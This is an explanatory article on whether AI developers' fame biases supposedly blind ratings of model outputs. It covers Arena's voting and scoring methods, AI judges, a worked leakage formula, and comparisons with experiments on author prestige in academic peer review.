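# Developer prestige in blind ratings of AI outputs

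## How AI outputs are rated with the developer's name hidden

In a blind rating, a person or another AI model (the rater) judges an AI model's output without being told which model produced it or which company or laboratory (the developer) built that model. An output is whatever the model returns in response to a user's request, such as an answer to a question, a poem, a picture, or a working web page.

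Developers vary widely in prestige, meaning how well known and well regarded they are. Evaluators hide their names because a rater who sees a famous name above an answer may give the answer credit it does not deserve. Arena, a public website where people compare AI models blind, reported in 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

Many AI tests need no rater, because multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key and programs can be run against tests. There is no such key for advice, a summary or a love letter. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed questions miss the back-and-forth of real use and can end up in training data over time, and that a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish for many complex tasks. So they asked people which output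 they preferred.

The AI outputs people prefer are not always the most accurate. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then tested the assistants on standard benchmarks and in a blind vote among people. Benchmark progress and human ratings correlated at 0.73, so the two mostly agreed, but the assistant with the best result on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth in the vote. A vote captures qualities that an answer key misses, but it is also open to influences, such as a developer's fame, that cannot change whether a multiple-choice answer is correct.

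Arena asks its users to pick the better of two answers, which researchers call a pairwise vote, rather than score each one. Pairwise votes don't require a shared grading scale, which Chiang and colleagues thought would be too difficult to get a large crowd to follow. One person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give nine.

### One vote on Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and then simply Arena.

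In what Arena calls a battle, a user types a request and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The user can vote for either response, a tie, or both bad, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Voting is voluntary, and a user who cannot decide may send follow-up requests to the same two models. After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next request, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Voters are unpaid, and most bring their own questions.

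Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous in its official rankings, according to its current *FAQ*. In Side by Side mode, the user picks two models by name, and Arena collects those votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings. In Direct mode, the user chats with one chosen model and ordinarily has nothing to vote on.

Direct mode has recently become a partial exception. Since March 2026 Arena has converted a tenth of Direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began counting the resulting votes on 12 May. Users in these battles have already read answers from a model they chose by name. Arena found that models from the same organisation as the chosen model had an advantage, and it now corrects the scores for this. The cause is unclear. A model may continue more smoothly from text written by another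 model from the same organisation, or users may prefer a style they already know.

Hiding a model's name doesn't work if the conversation reveals it, and a user can simply ask. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". In July 2025 Arena described a stronger filter, in which an AI classifier flags conversations where the user tries to extract the model's identity. Arena drops the flagged conversations, which accounted for fewer than 4% of votes. In January 2026 it began to apply its vote filters more consistently. These filters can't detect a user who recognises a model by its writing and doesn't mention it.

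Researchers running smaller blind votes have used the same format and added their own checks. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they tested attention with comparisons that included one off-topic answer (voters passed 100 of 102). They kept 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes in the first round, and 1,003 of those picked a winner. Such checks remove careless votes, but they don't remove votes from careful voters who have guessed the developer.

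### From votes to scores

A pile of votes between ever-changing pairs is not yet a ranking. Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. Write *a* and *b* for the strengths of models A and B, and *p* for the chance that a rater prefers A's answer. The log-odds that A beats B equal A's strength minus B's:

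log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b*

Two models of equal strength each get half the votes. The logarithm is natural, so a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model about 73% of the votes. Vote shares depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change them.

A computer fits the model by searching for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula can also estimate results for AI models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C by the same margin, the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which means A would win about 69% of the time. Huang and colleagues followed Arena's method and counted a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side.

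Leaderboards stretch these strengths onto the scale of Elo, the rating system that chess players use. On that scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly ten to one. For a lead of *D* points the expected win rate is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Arena at first reported actual Elo scores, which change slightly after every battle. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated this way never settles on a model's true strength, even if the model has one, whereas a score fitted to all the votes at once does.

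For example, on Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026, with ties left out, the first-place model had 1550 points and the twentieth-place model had 1501. Dividing the 49-point lead by 400 gives 0.1225, and 10 to that power is about 1.33. The odds are therefore 1.33 to 1, so the leader should win about 57% of decisive votes between the two.

| Lead in points | Odds of a win | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
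| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 35 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 49 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If something unrelated to quality raised a model's win rate against equal opponents from 50% to 51%, its score would rise by about 7 points, enough to bring the twentieth-place model level with the thirteenth. Random error is of similar size. The leader's score of 1550 was based on only 3,309 votes and had a margin of error of 13 points either way, while the twentieth model, with nearly 100,000 votes, had a margin of 4. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the public list. More votes reduce random error but don't correct a bias that many voters share.

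The formula can include extra terms. Arena's default ranking has terms for the length and formatting of answers, so that a model gains less from style alone. To correct for battles inside Direct chats, Arena added a term for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier answers. The fit then attributes the advantage of sharing an organisation to that term instead of to the model.

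Statisticians have objections to the method. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), for instance, points out that the original Arena work assumed one score per model without testing the assumption. The more important limit for blind rating is that the method counts a vote as one win whether the voter chose a letter about a boiler because it was better or because it sounded as if it came from a favourite company.

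### AI judges

Human votes are slow to gather, so evaluators often have another AI model, called an AI judge, compare the answers. The judge's prompt contains the user's original request, the two answers and an instruction to choose the better one. Some judges score a single answer instead. Huang and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks, nine of which relied on an AI judge. The chat benchmarks that used a judge tracked human votes most closely, and the correlation for one of them, WildBench, reached 0.95.

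To blind an AI judge, the evaluator leaves the names of the models and their developers out of the prompt and gives the answers neutral labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". An answer can still mention its own maker, so a careful evaluator also searches the answers for names. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, strong models agree with human preferences about as often as people agree with one another, but they favour answers in particular positions and of particular lengths. Its experiments therefore balanced which answer came first. An evaluator can also run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

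Arena has built a more specialised rater, AutoEval, which its *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026. AutoEval uses a reward model, an AI model trained to score a single answer by how much people would like it. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that one beats the other, and uses that probability in place of a human vote. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models acting as judges. For models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026, the AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human ranking.

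A reward model trained to predict human votes learns whatever influences those votes. If voters favour the recognisable style of a famous developer, the model can learn the same preference, even if its training data doesn't include developers' names.

### Single-blind and double-blind review

Academic publishing has had this problem for much longer. Journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to assess a paper before accepting it, which is called peer review. In single-blind review, the reviewers see the authors' names, but the authors do not see the reviewers' names. In double-blind review, neither side sees the other's names. A vote in Side by Side mode resembles single-blind review because the rater knows whose work it is, while an ordinary Arena battle resembles double-blind review.

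Removing the developer's name from an answer may not hide who the developer is, because the writing style that raters are judging might also identify it. Arena also reveals the models' names after every battle, so regular users see many correctly labeled answers and get practice at guessing who produced the next one.

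## What it means for prestige to leak through a blind rating

A blind rating can still favour a famous developer if raters guess who made an output and the guess sways them. The argument that this happens has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters form beliefs about which developer made an output.
2. Those beliefs change the ratings they give.
3. The changes favour well-known developers.
4. Therefore, blind scores overstate the quality of well-known developers' outputs.

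No known study tests the whole argument with human raters, and each premise could turn out to be false.

A voter who thinks "that sounds like ChatGPT" has formed a belief about the source, even if the voter is unsure or wrong. The first premise would fail if different developers' outputs were indistinguishable, or if voters never wondered about the source. Some evaluators design their studies to reduce this risk. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had experts compare pairs of answers from medical AI tools, and randomly assigned each expert to see the answers with or without citations. The main analysis used the version without citations, because an answer's sources and citation style might reveal the vendor. This precaution doesn't show that any expert guessed correctly.

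The voter's beliefs about who made each output also have to differ. If a voter assumes that ChatGPT wrote both answers, any credit for the name goes to both and cancels out.

The second premise would fail if raters guessed the source and judged the text on its merits anyway. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports a related case. A hundred annotators compared AI-generated answers with real answers from an online platform, and said which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. So raters can agree almost unanimously about the source without that belief determining which answer they prefer. The belief may still have had some effect, because the two percentages don't show whether the AI answers would have won by more if the annotators had thought people wrote them.

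The third premise is that people favour the developers they have heard of, but the best-known developer is not always the favourite. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked AI models about brands in 42 product categories. The models most often said Siri when asked to name an AI assistant, but picked Claude when they had to choose one. The most-named brand differed from the most-picked brand in 26 of the categories. Those were the choices of AI models, but a human voter can also know a company well and dislike it.

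Even if all three premises hold, a famous developer gains only relative to others. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, make this point about scientific papers. Suppose an author's reputation is *π*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average author's is *π̄*. If reviewers who can see the names give reputation a weight of *γ*, then showing the names changes the author's expected rating by

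Δ = *γ* (*π* − *π̄*)

The change is positive for authors with above-average reputations and negative for those with below-average ones, so reputation shifts credit from less established authors to more established ones. The same holds on a leaderboard, where a model that wins undeservedly gives its opponent an undeserved loss. Zhao and colleagues assume that a blind reviewer treats every author as having average reputation. Prestige leaks when that assumption fails because the reviewer has guessed who the author is.

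### A formula for leakage

Leakage is the part of a blind rating that comes from beliefs about the developer and not from the output's quality. A simple model, offered here as an illustration, needs two quantities for each developer *d*. One is the probability *P* that the rater believes *d* made the output. The other is the name effect *n*, which is how much that belief changes the log-odds of the output winning a vote when the output itself stays the same. Multiply the two for each developer and add up the results:

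*L* = *P*₁*n*₁ + *P*₂*n*₂ + *P*₃*n*₃ + …

A rater who has no idea who made the output adds nothing to leakage. A name effect can also be negative. Suppose voters attribute an answer to a popular developer (name effect 0.30) in 50% of votes, to an unpopular one (−0.20) in 30%, and to nobody in the other 20%. Leakage is then 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.09.

Leakage adds a second difference to the Bradley–Terry formula:

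log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = (*a* − *b*) + (*L*ᴬ − *L*ᴮ)

A leaderboard fitted to the votes alone can't separate the two parts. It reports *a* + *L*ᴬ as model A's strength.

In another example, again with invented numbers, two outputs are of equal quality. Voters recognise the first as a famous developer's work in 40% of votes but cannot tell who made the second, and the name effect is 0.30. Leakage is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which gives the famous developer 53% of the votes instead of 50%. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), so the advantage is about 21 points, more than two-fifths of the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

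The formula depends on what voters believe, whether or not they are right. If a little-known developer trains its model to write like the famous developer's, and voters mistake its output for that developer's in 90% of votes, the imitator gains about 47 points.

| Share of votes in which the rater believes the famous developer made the output | Leakage in log-odds | Win rate against an equal, unidentified rival | Elo points |
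|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 53% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 57% | 47 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 57% | 52 |

This leaves a gap in the four-step argument. Leakage raises the scores of the developers voters think of only if voters match those developers to the right outputs. If voters often guess wrong, some of the credit for a famous name goes to companies whose models imitate the famous one, and blind scores overstate those imitators instead.

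The model's main assumption is that guessing a developer's name affects a rater as much as being told it. A passing guess might matter less, because the rater barely trusts it. It might also matter more, because a rater who sees a name knows to guard against it, while one who has half-recognised a style may not notice the influence. People are poor at detecting such influences on themselves. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes a study in which shoppers compared pairs of socks and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When researchers asked, the shoppers denied that position had mattered and praised the socks.

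The model also assumes that the belief comes before the judgment. A voter may instead find an answer excellent and then conclude that a leading laboratory made it. That belief did not affect the rating, but the formula would count it as leakage.

It matters much less whether "40%" means that 40% of voters are sure or that every voter is 40% sure. With a name effect of 0.30, the two readings give win rates within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

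In the model, a name shifts the log-odds of winning by the same amount in every contest, so leakage changes the most votes when the outputs are close. A shift of 0.12 raises a 50% win rate to 53% but a 95% win rate only to about 95.5%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Among papers whose authors a reviewer could have found online, one step up in institutional reputation went with a 2.5-point rise in the percentage of papers rated at least 4.5 out of 10, close to the borderline for acceptance. The rise was only 0.2 points for a rating of at least 2, and 0.3 points for at least 7. Some of this reflects better papers from better-known institutions rather than the effect of names.

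### Effects that look like leakage

Leakage passes through a belief about the developer. Several other things can raise a famous developer's blind score without any such belief.

The most obvious reason a famous developer might do well in blind ratings is that its models may be better. Famous developers have more money and staff than most, and many became famous by making good models. Two models from the same developer can also get different ratings. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues gave the March version of GPT-4 a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. OpenAI made both, so its prestige alone can't explain the gap.

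Researchers often use blind ratings to separate quality from reputation. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) measured the quality of papers submitted to a computing conference by their average score from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names. It counted as bias whatever effects remained after allowing for that score. This is reasonable if reputation doesn't affect the blind scores. If some of the blind reviewers recognised the authors, part of the effect of reputation would count as quality and the study would understate the bias. The measure is also noisy, since the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38.

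It is harder to tell whether prestige has leaked or the rater simply liked a style without knowing its source. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed 241,768 Arena battles and found consistent differences between developers' answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, while Anthropic's models rarely used them and wrote shorter answers. Voters preferred a positive tone and disliked tentative answers, and they valued bold text, tables and lists most when they wanted information or practical guidance.

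Suppose a voter compares two travel plans and chooses the one with a table. The table may have made the plan easier to read, or it may have made the voter think of ChatGPT. Only the second case is leakage, and we can't tell from the vote alone which one happened.

Arena's corrections for length and formatting have the same problem. When *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) introduced them, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This shows that style and votes are correlated, but not why. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and note that longer answers may also be better. Such a correction removes some leakage, some honest liking for a style and perhaps some quality, in unknown proportions. It also leaves in place any leakage through cues it doesn't measure, such as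 a model's characteristic phrases.

Self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own model's outputs, also differs from prestige, because an obscure model can favour itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference persisted with the names hidden and weakened slightly when researchers revealed them, which suggests that the judges were responding mainly to familiar features of the text.

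Deliberate vote manipulation is a separate problem, because the voter isn't giving an honest judgment. Blind arenas such as the one in *SlopBench* (2026) limit it by checking that visitors are human, setting minimum reading times and capping how fast people can vote.

### A "brand premium" with the names hidden

One experiment seems to show leakage directly. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 American adults who had used AI before to compare four models, labelled only as Models A to D: ChatGPT 5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each person read all four models' answers to three requests: an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and advice on a holiday. They rated the answers on clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality, then chose one model and said how much of a $15 allowance they would pay for access to it.

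Karim wanted to know whether people pay more for text they find beautiful. Overall, a one-point rise in a model's aesthetic score, which averaged prose quality and originality, went with a bid only 52 cents higher, a difference well within the range of chance. But among people who chose ChatGPT, the same rise went with a bid $3.77 higher (*p* = 0.024). Karim calls this a "brand premium" and suggests that ChatGPT has a "brand aesthetic" that users recognise and value.

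The word "premium" suggests that people paid more for ChatGPT, but they didn't. The $3.77 is a slope. It compares people who chose ChatGPT and liked its style a lot with people who chose ChatGPT and liked its style less. The average bids and choices give no sign of an advantage for the famous name:

| Model | Share of participants choosing it | Average bid | Extra bid per point of aesthetic score |
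|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.1% | $5.50 | $3.77 |
| Claude | 17.1% | $5.90 | $0.32 |
| Gemini | 35.0% | $6.50 | $0.21 |
| Grok | 30.8% | $8.10 | −$0.72 |

If participants had recognised ChatGPT and valued the name, they should have chosen it more often or bid more for it than its text deserved. Instead, ChatGPT received the lowest average bid and tied with Claude for being chosen least often.

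The slope is also weak evidence. Only about 20 people chose ChatGPT. Karim ran the regression separately for four models, and if none of the slopes were real, there would still be about a 9% chance of at least one *p*-value as low as 0.024. Karim told participants how the auction worked but didn't carry out the payments, so the bids were hypothetical.

Even a solid slope wouldn't show that participants recognized the models. Karim doesn't report asking them who they thought had made each model, so the study can't show whether those who bid more had ChatGPT in mind. They may just have cared more about good prose. Karim also says that hiding the names ensures that bids reflect the content and not the trademark, but later uses the brand to explain a pattern in those bids.

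The study doesn't rule leakage out, either. Each model kept the same letter across all three tasks, so participants had several chances to recognise a style. ChatGPT's text might have done even worse if no one had recognised it. With 20 people and bids that typically varied by about $4, the average of $5.50 is uncertain by nearly $2 either way. To detect leakage, Karim would have needed to record participants' guesses and measure how much believing a name changes the bid for the same text.

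### Is reputation legitimate evidence?

When quality is hard to check, a developer's record is useful information, even though we have so far treated leakage as an error. For example, a voter who asks about a drug interaction usually can't verify the answer. If one developer's models have rarely invented medical facts and another's often have, the voter has good reason to trust the answer from the first developer's model more.

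The philosopher Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, turns this idea into a mathematical model of an editor who wants only to publish the best papers. The editor never sees a paper's true quality and has just a reviewer's imperfect report, *r*. If the editor also knows the average quality of the author's work, *μ*, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = *w* *r* + (1 − *w*) *μ*

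The weight *w* approaches 1 as the reviewer becomes more accurate. When *w* is one half and the reviewer gives a paper 8 out of 10, the editor should estimate 7 if the author's papers average 6, and 8.5 if they average 9. Heesen proves that such an editor accepts better papers, on average, from authors the editor knows than from strangers, even if the two groups are equally good overall. Heesen cites studies of economics and accounting journals with a similar result, in which papers by authors with ties to the editor later received more citations.

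The benefit disappears if reviewers judge quality perfectly, or if they learn nothing about a paper from knowing who wrote it. Heesen argues that the second condition holds in mathematics, because a proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it. By the same logic, reputation should matter little for a web page that a voter can open and try, and more for medical advice. Heesen's editor also knows how good each author's work really is, whereas public fame is a rougher guide. If the editor is prejudiced against a group of authors, the journal accepts lower-quality work, which can outweigh the benefit.

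Names also help reviewers agree. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021) found that reviewers at a leading computer science conference disagreed more once the conference hid the authors' names. The names may have given reviewers useful information, or they may have triggered a shared bias, which also produces agreement. The paper points out that reviewing can improve even as agreement falls.

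The best reply to the case for reputation comes from forensic science. Thompson imagines a fingerprint examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print belongs to a suspect, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Confessions are usually true, so an examiner who now reports a match is more likely to be right. But the jury also hears about the confession and treats it and the match as independent evidence, even though the examiner partly based the match on the confession. Thompson calls it the criminalist's paradox that examiners can make the court more likely to err by using everything they know to make their own conclusions more accurate.

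Suppose an examiner who knows nothing about the case would wrongly declare a match for 1 in 10,000 pairs of prints from different people. Thompson calculates that if hearing about the confession raises that rate to 1 in 1,000, a match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal.

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, made the same distinction in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*. A fact is relevant to the examiner's task only if it helps the examiner judge how likely the observed features of the prints would be if the suspect had left them, or if someone else had. The surface a print came from is relevant because a curved surface distorts prints. A confession is irrelevant to this task, even though it makes a match more probable.

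People who read an AI leaderboard already know which developers are famous. Suppose a reader thinks, from reputation alone, that the odds are 3 to 1 that a famous developer's model is better than a rival's. Votes based only on the outputs would double those odds to 6 to 1. But if the voters have already factored in the same reputation, the score alone reflects odds of 6 to 1. A reader who treats that score as independent evidence counts reputation twice, multiplying 3 by 6 to get 18 to 1.

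The error can also reinforce itself. Caoui notes that developers cite Arena rankings in their announcements and promotions, and that the rankings influence how the industry sees a model's quality. If reputation raises a score and the score then raises the reputation, a developer could keep its position after its models stopped deserving it, and a weak new release could take longer to detect.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the rating is for. Heesen's editor and a person choosing which AI model to consult about a drug both make the final decision, so they have reason to use the author's or developer's record. A voter in a blind comparison supplies one piece of evidence to people who will add what they know about the developer themselves, so the score should leave reputation out.

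Some organisations might adopt whichever model ranks first without considering anything else. Taking reputation into account could then improve their choice, but leakage would be a bad way to do it. An organisation that wants to use a developer's record can look it up under the developer's real name and decide how much weight to give it. With leakage, the credit goes to whichever model voters think is the famous developer's, which is why the imitator in the example gained 47 points and the famous developer only 21. Heesen also argues that favouring known authors is unfair, even where readers benefit, because a good paper by a stranger can be rejected when the same paper by an acquaintance would have been accepted. A new developer with an excellent model could make the same complaint.

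## Prestige in peer review, with authors' names shown and hidden

Researchers have tested the effect of names most thoroughly in academic peer review, because a journal or conference can show a paper's authors to some reviewers and hide them from others. The difference between the two groups' ratings gives an estimate of that effect. Researchers have also asked double-blind reviewers whether they knew who the authors were, to estimate how often reviewers recognize authors whose names are hidden.

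### When reviewers can see the names

In a notorious 1982 study, Peters and Ceci took twelve prestigious published papers, replaced the authors with invented ones from obscure, invented institutions, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. Editors or reviewers caught three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the real names for comparison, and some would probably have been rejected anyway. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* recounts the study and also cites a test at a large machine learning conference, which implied that a repeat of the selection would accept only 38–64% of the same papers.

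Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran a better controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They split 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed the authors' names and institutions to only one group. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They measured how much more often reviewers who saw the names recommended papers from prestigious authors or institutions than the other group's scores would predict.

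Among papers with equal blind scores, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63. A famous author was one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications in total. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from the top 50 universities in computer science and 2.10 for papers with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A multiplier of 2.10 raises the chance of a positive recommendation from about 14% to 25% for a paper of average blind quality with none of the other characteristics in the analysis.

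Showing the names raised some scores and lowered others without raising the average. On a scale from −6 to 6, the average score was −2.07 with names and −1.90 without, a difference well within the range of chance. Zhao and colleagues' formula predicts the same pattern.

The multipliers are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for famous authors of about 1.05 to 2.5. Reviewers also influenced which papers they received by bidding for them. Those who saw the names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who didn't) and tended to favour top institutions. Some of the apparent name effect may therefore come from which reviewers got which papers.

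The blind scores were also too noisy to capture every difference in quality, so some of the apparent effect of names could come from famous authors writing better papers. On the other hand, Tomkins and colleagues gave both groups copies of the papers without names, and names appeared only in the reviewing system. They think this more likely weakened the measured effect than strengthened it.

Okike and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring quality by sending every reviewer at an orthopaedics journal the same manuscript, a fabricated study of communication during surgery. Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as its authors, and the rest saw no names. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared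 with 68% of those who didn't, so showing the names roughly tripled the odds of a recommendation to accept.

Okike's team planted five subtle errors in the manuscript. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), Okike said reviewers in both groups found fewer than one on average. Those who saw the names still rated the methods and most other aspects about one point higher out of ten. There is no sign that the names made reviewers read less carefully, but they found so few errors that the test could hardly have detected such an effect. The experiment had 119 reviewers and one manuscript. It didn't include a version with little-known authors, so it can't show whether obscure names would have lowered the paper's ratings.

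*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) added that missing version. The study used a real finance paper by two people from the same institute: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,000 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

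| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Showing Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2 compared with showing no name, and showing Inoua's name halved them. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers couldn't find its authors by searching for the title.

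As Heesen argued, an author's record can be good evidence when a paper is hard to check, and some of these reviewers may have reasoned that way. But that doesn't explain why reviewers also rated the figures and tables as more appropriate under Smith's name, since they could see those for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises a person's ratings of everything connected with it.

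In two further conditions, the invitation did name the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they agreed judged the paper more mildly, and its disadvantage against the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment is limited by its use of one paper and two names, and reviewers may have inferred different nationalities from the names as well as different degrees of fame.

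### Small and mixed effects

A much larger experiment found that authors' affiliation had almost no effect on ratings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate one abstract each. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, but the authors' affiliation varied between a leading American university such as Harvard, a lower-status American university and a lower-status university elsewhere.

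The differences in average ratings were close to zero. On a scale from 4 to 20 points, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than about 0.3 points in either direction. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of the two favoured the lower-status university. The results were much the same among participants who correctly remembered the affiliation, so inattention doesn't explain them.

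In an older study, run between 1987 and 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, the type of review made no significant difference for authors at the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions, but authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. Okike also acknowledged that several randomised studies from the 1990s had found no bias.

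Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with authors' names shown and with them hidden. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), they randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers to one system or the other, and each submission received at least three reviews under each. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with more senior co-authors, as a prestige effect would predict. But they also favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists, and they rated papers by Asian first authors lower than those by White first authors. Names can convey seniority, career stage and ethnicity, and the combined effect of these was not simply a preference for famous authors.

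Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other. The names don't account for all the disagreement, because two groups of reviewers working under the same system would also disagree. INFORMS quotes Pleskac as saying that variation between reviewers was by far the strongest effect.

Pleskac and colleagues also tested whether names help reviewers pick better work. If reputation is useful evidence, ratings made with names shown should predict a submission's later success better than ratings made with names hidden. Instead, both sets of ratings predicted eventual publication and the quality of poster presentations about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of talks. The test is limited because only accepted submissions could become talks.

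### Why the results differ

To put the results on one scale, the table gives the number by which prestige multiplied the odds of a favourable judgment. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Experiment | What reviewers judged | Comparison | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomkins and colleagues | 500 full papers | Famous author or not, at equal blind scores | 1.63 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | 500 full papers | Top company or not, at equal blind scores | 2.10 |
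| Okike and colleagues | One fabricated manuscript | Two eminent surgeons or no name | About 3.1 |
| Huber and colleagues | One full paper | Nobel laureate or no name | About 3.2 |
| Huber and colleagues | One full paper | Nobel laureate or novice | About 6.5 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Six abstracts | University and country of differing status | 0.86 to 1.05 |

Differences in the size of the prestige gap explain much of this pattern. Smith had more than a thousand times as many citations as Inoua, and orthopaedic surgeons would know the past presidents of their own academy. Nielsen's abstracts had invented authors, so the university's name was the only sign of prestige. An affiliation is a weaker clue than a personal record because every large university employs both excellent and mediocre researchers.

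Stakes probably matter as well. Nielsen and colleagues note that their participants' decisions had no consequences, and that status might matter more when reviewers have something to lose. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) supports this. The American Heart Association showed authors' names to the reviewers of its conference abstracts in 2000 and 2001, then began to hide them. These reviewers were also judging abstracts, but for a real meeting. American authors and prestigious American institutions had a larger advantage when names were visible. However, the study compared different years, so other changes could have contributed.

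An abstract is also much shorter than a paper, which could make the effect of a name larger or smaller. An abstract contains little that a reader can check, and in Heesen's formula, a reader with weaker evidence about the work should give more weight to the author's reputation, which would make the effect larger. But a full paper contains many debatable choices, which a reviewer may read more charitably if the author is respected, and this would make the effect smaller for abstracts. No experiment has varied the length of the text while holding stakes and prestige constant, so we can only guess how much length matters.

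These explanations don't account for Blank's result. Blank's reviewers judged full papers for a leading journal, with careers at stake, and authors from the top institutions gained nothing measurable from having their names shown. This may be because many of the reviewers who couldn't see the names knew who the authors were.

### A conference that stopped showing names

The machine learning conference ICLR moved from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. In *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy used the change to look for an effect of prestige. They measured prestige by authors' earlier citations and divided each year's submissions into three equal groups.

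Scores for the most prestigious third fell significantly after ICLR began hiding authors' names, while scores for the other two groups showed no significant change. A check comparing 2018 with 2019, when names were hidden in both years, found no such fall. A simpler analysis that assumed a straight-line relationship between prestige and bias found no bias, which suggests that only authors near the top received a bonus. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly. ICLR accepted about half of its submissions at the time, and many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to get in without the bonus.

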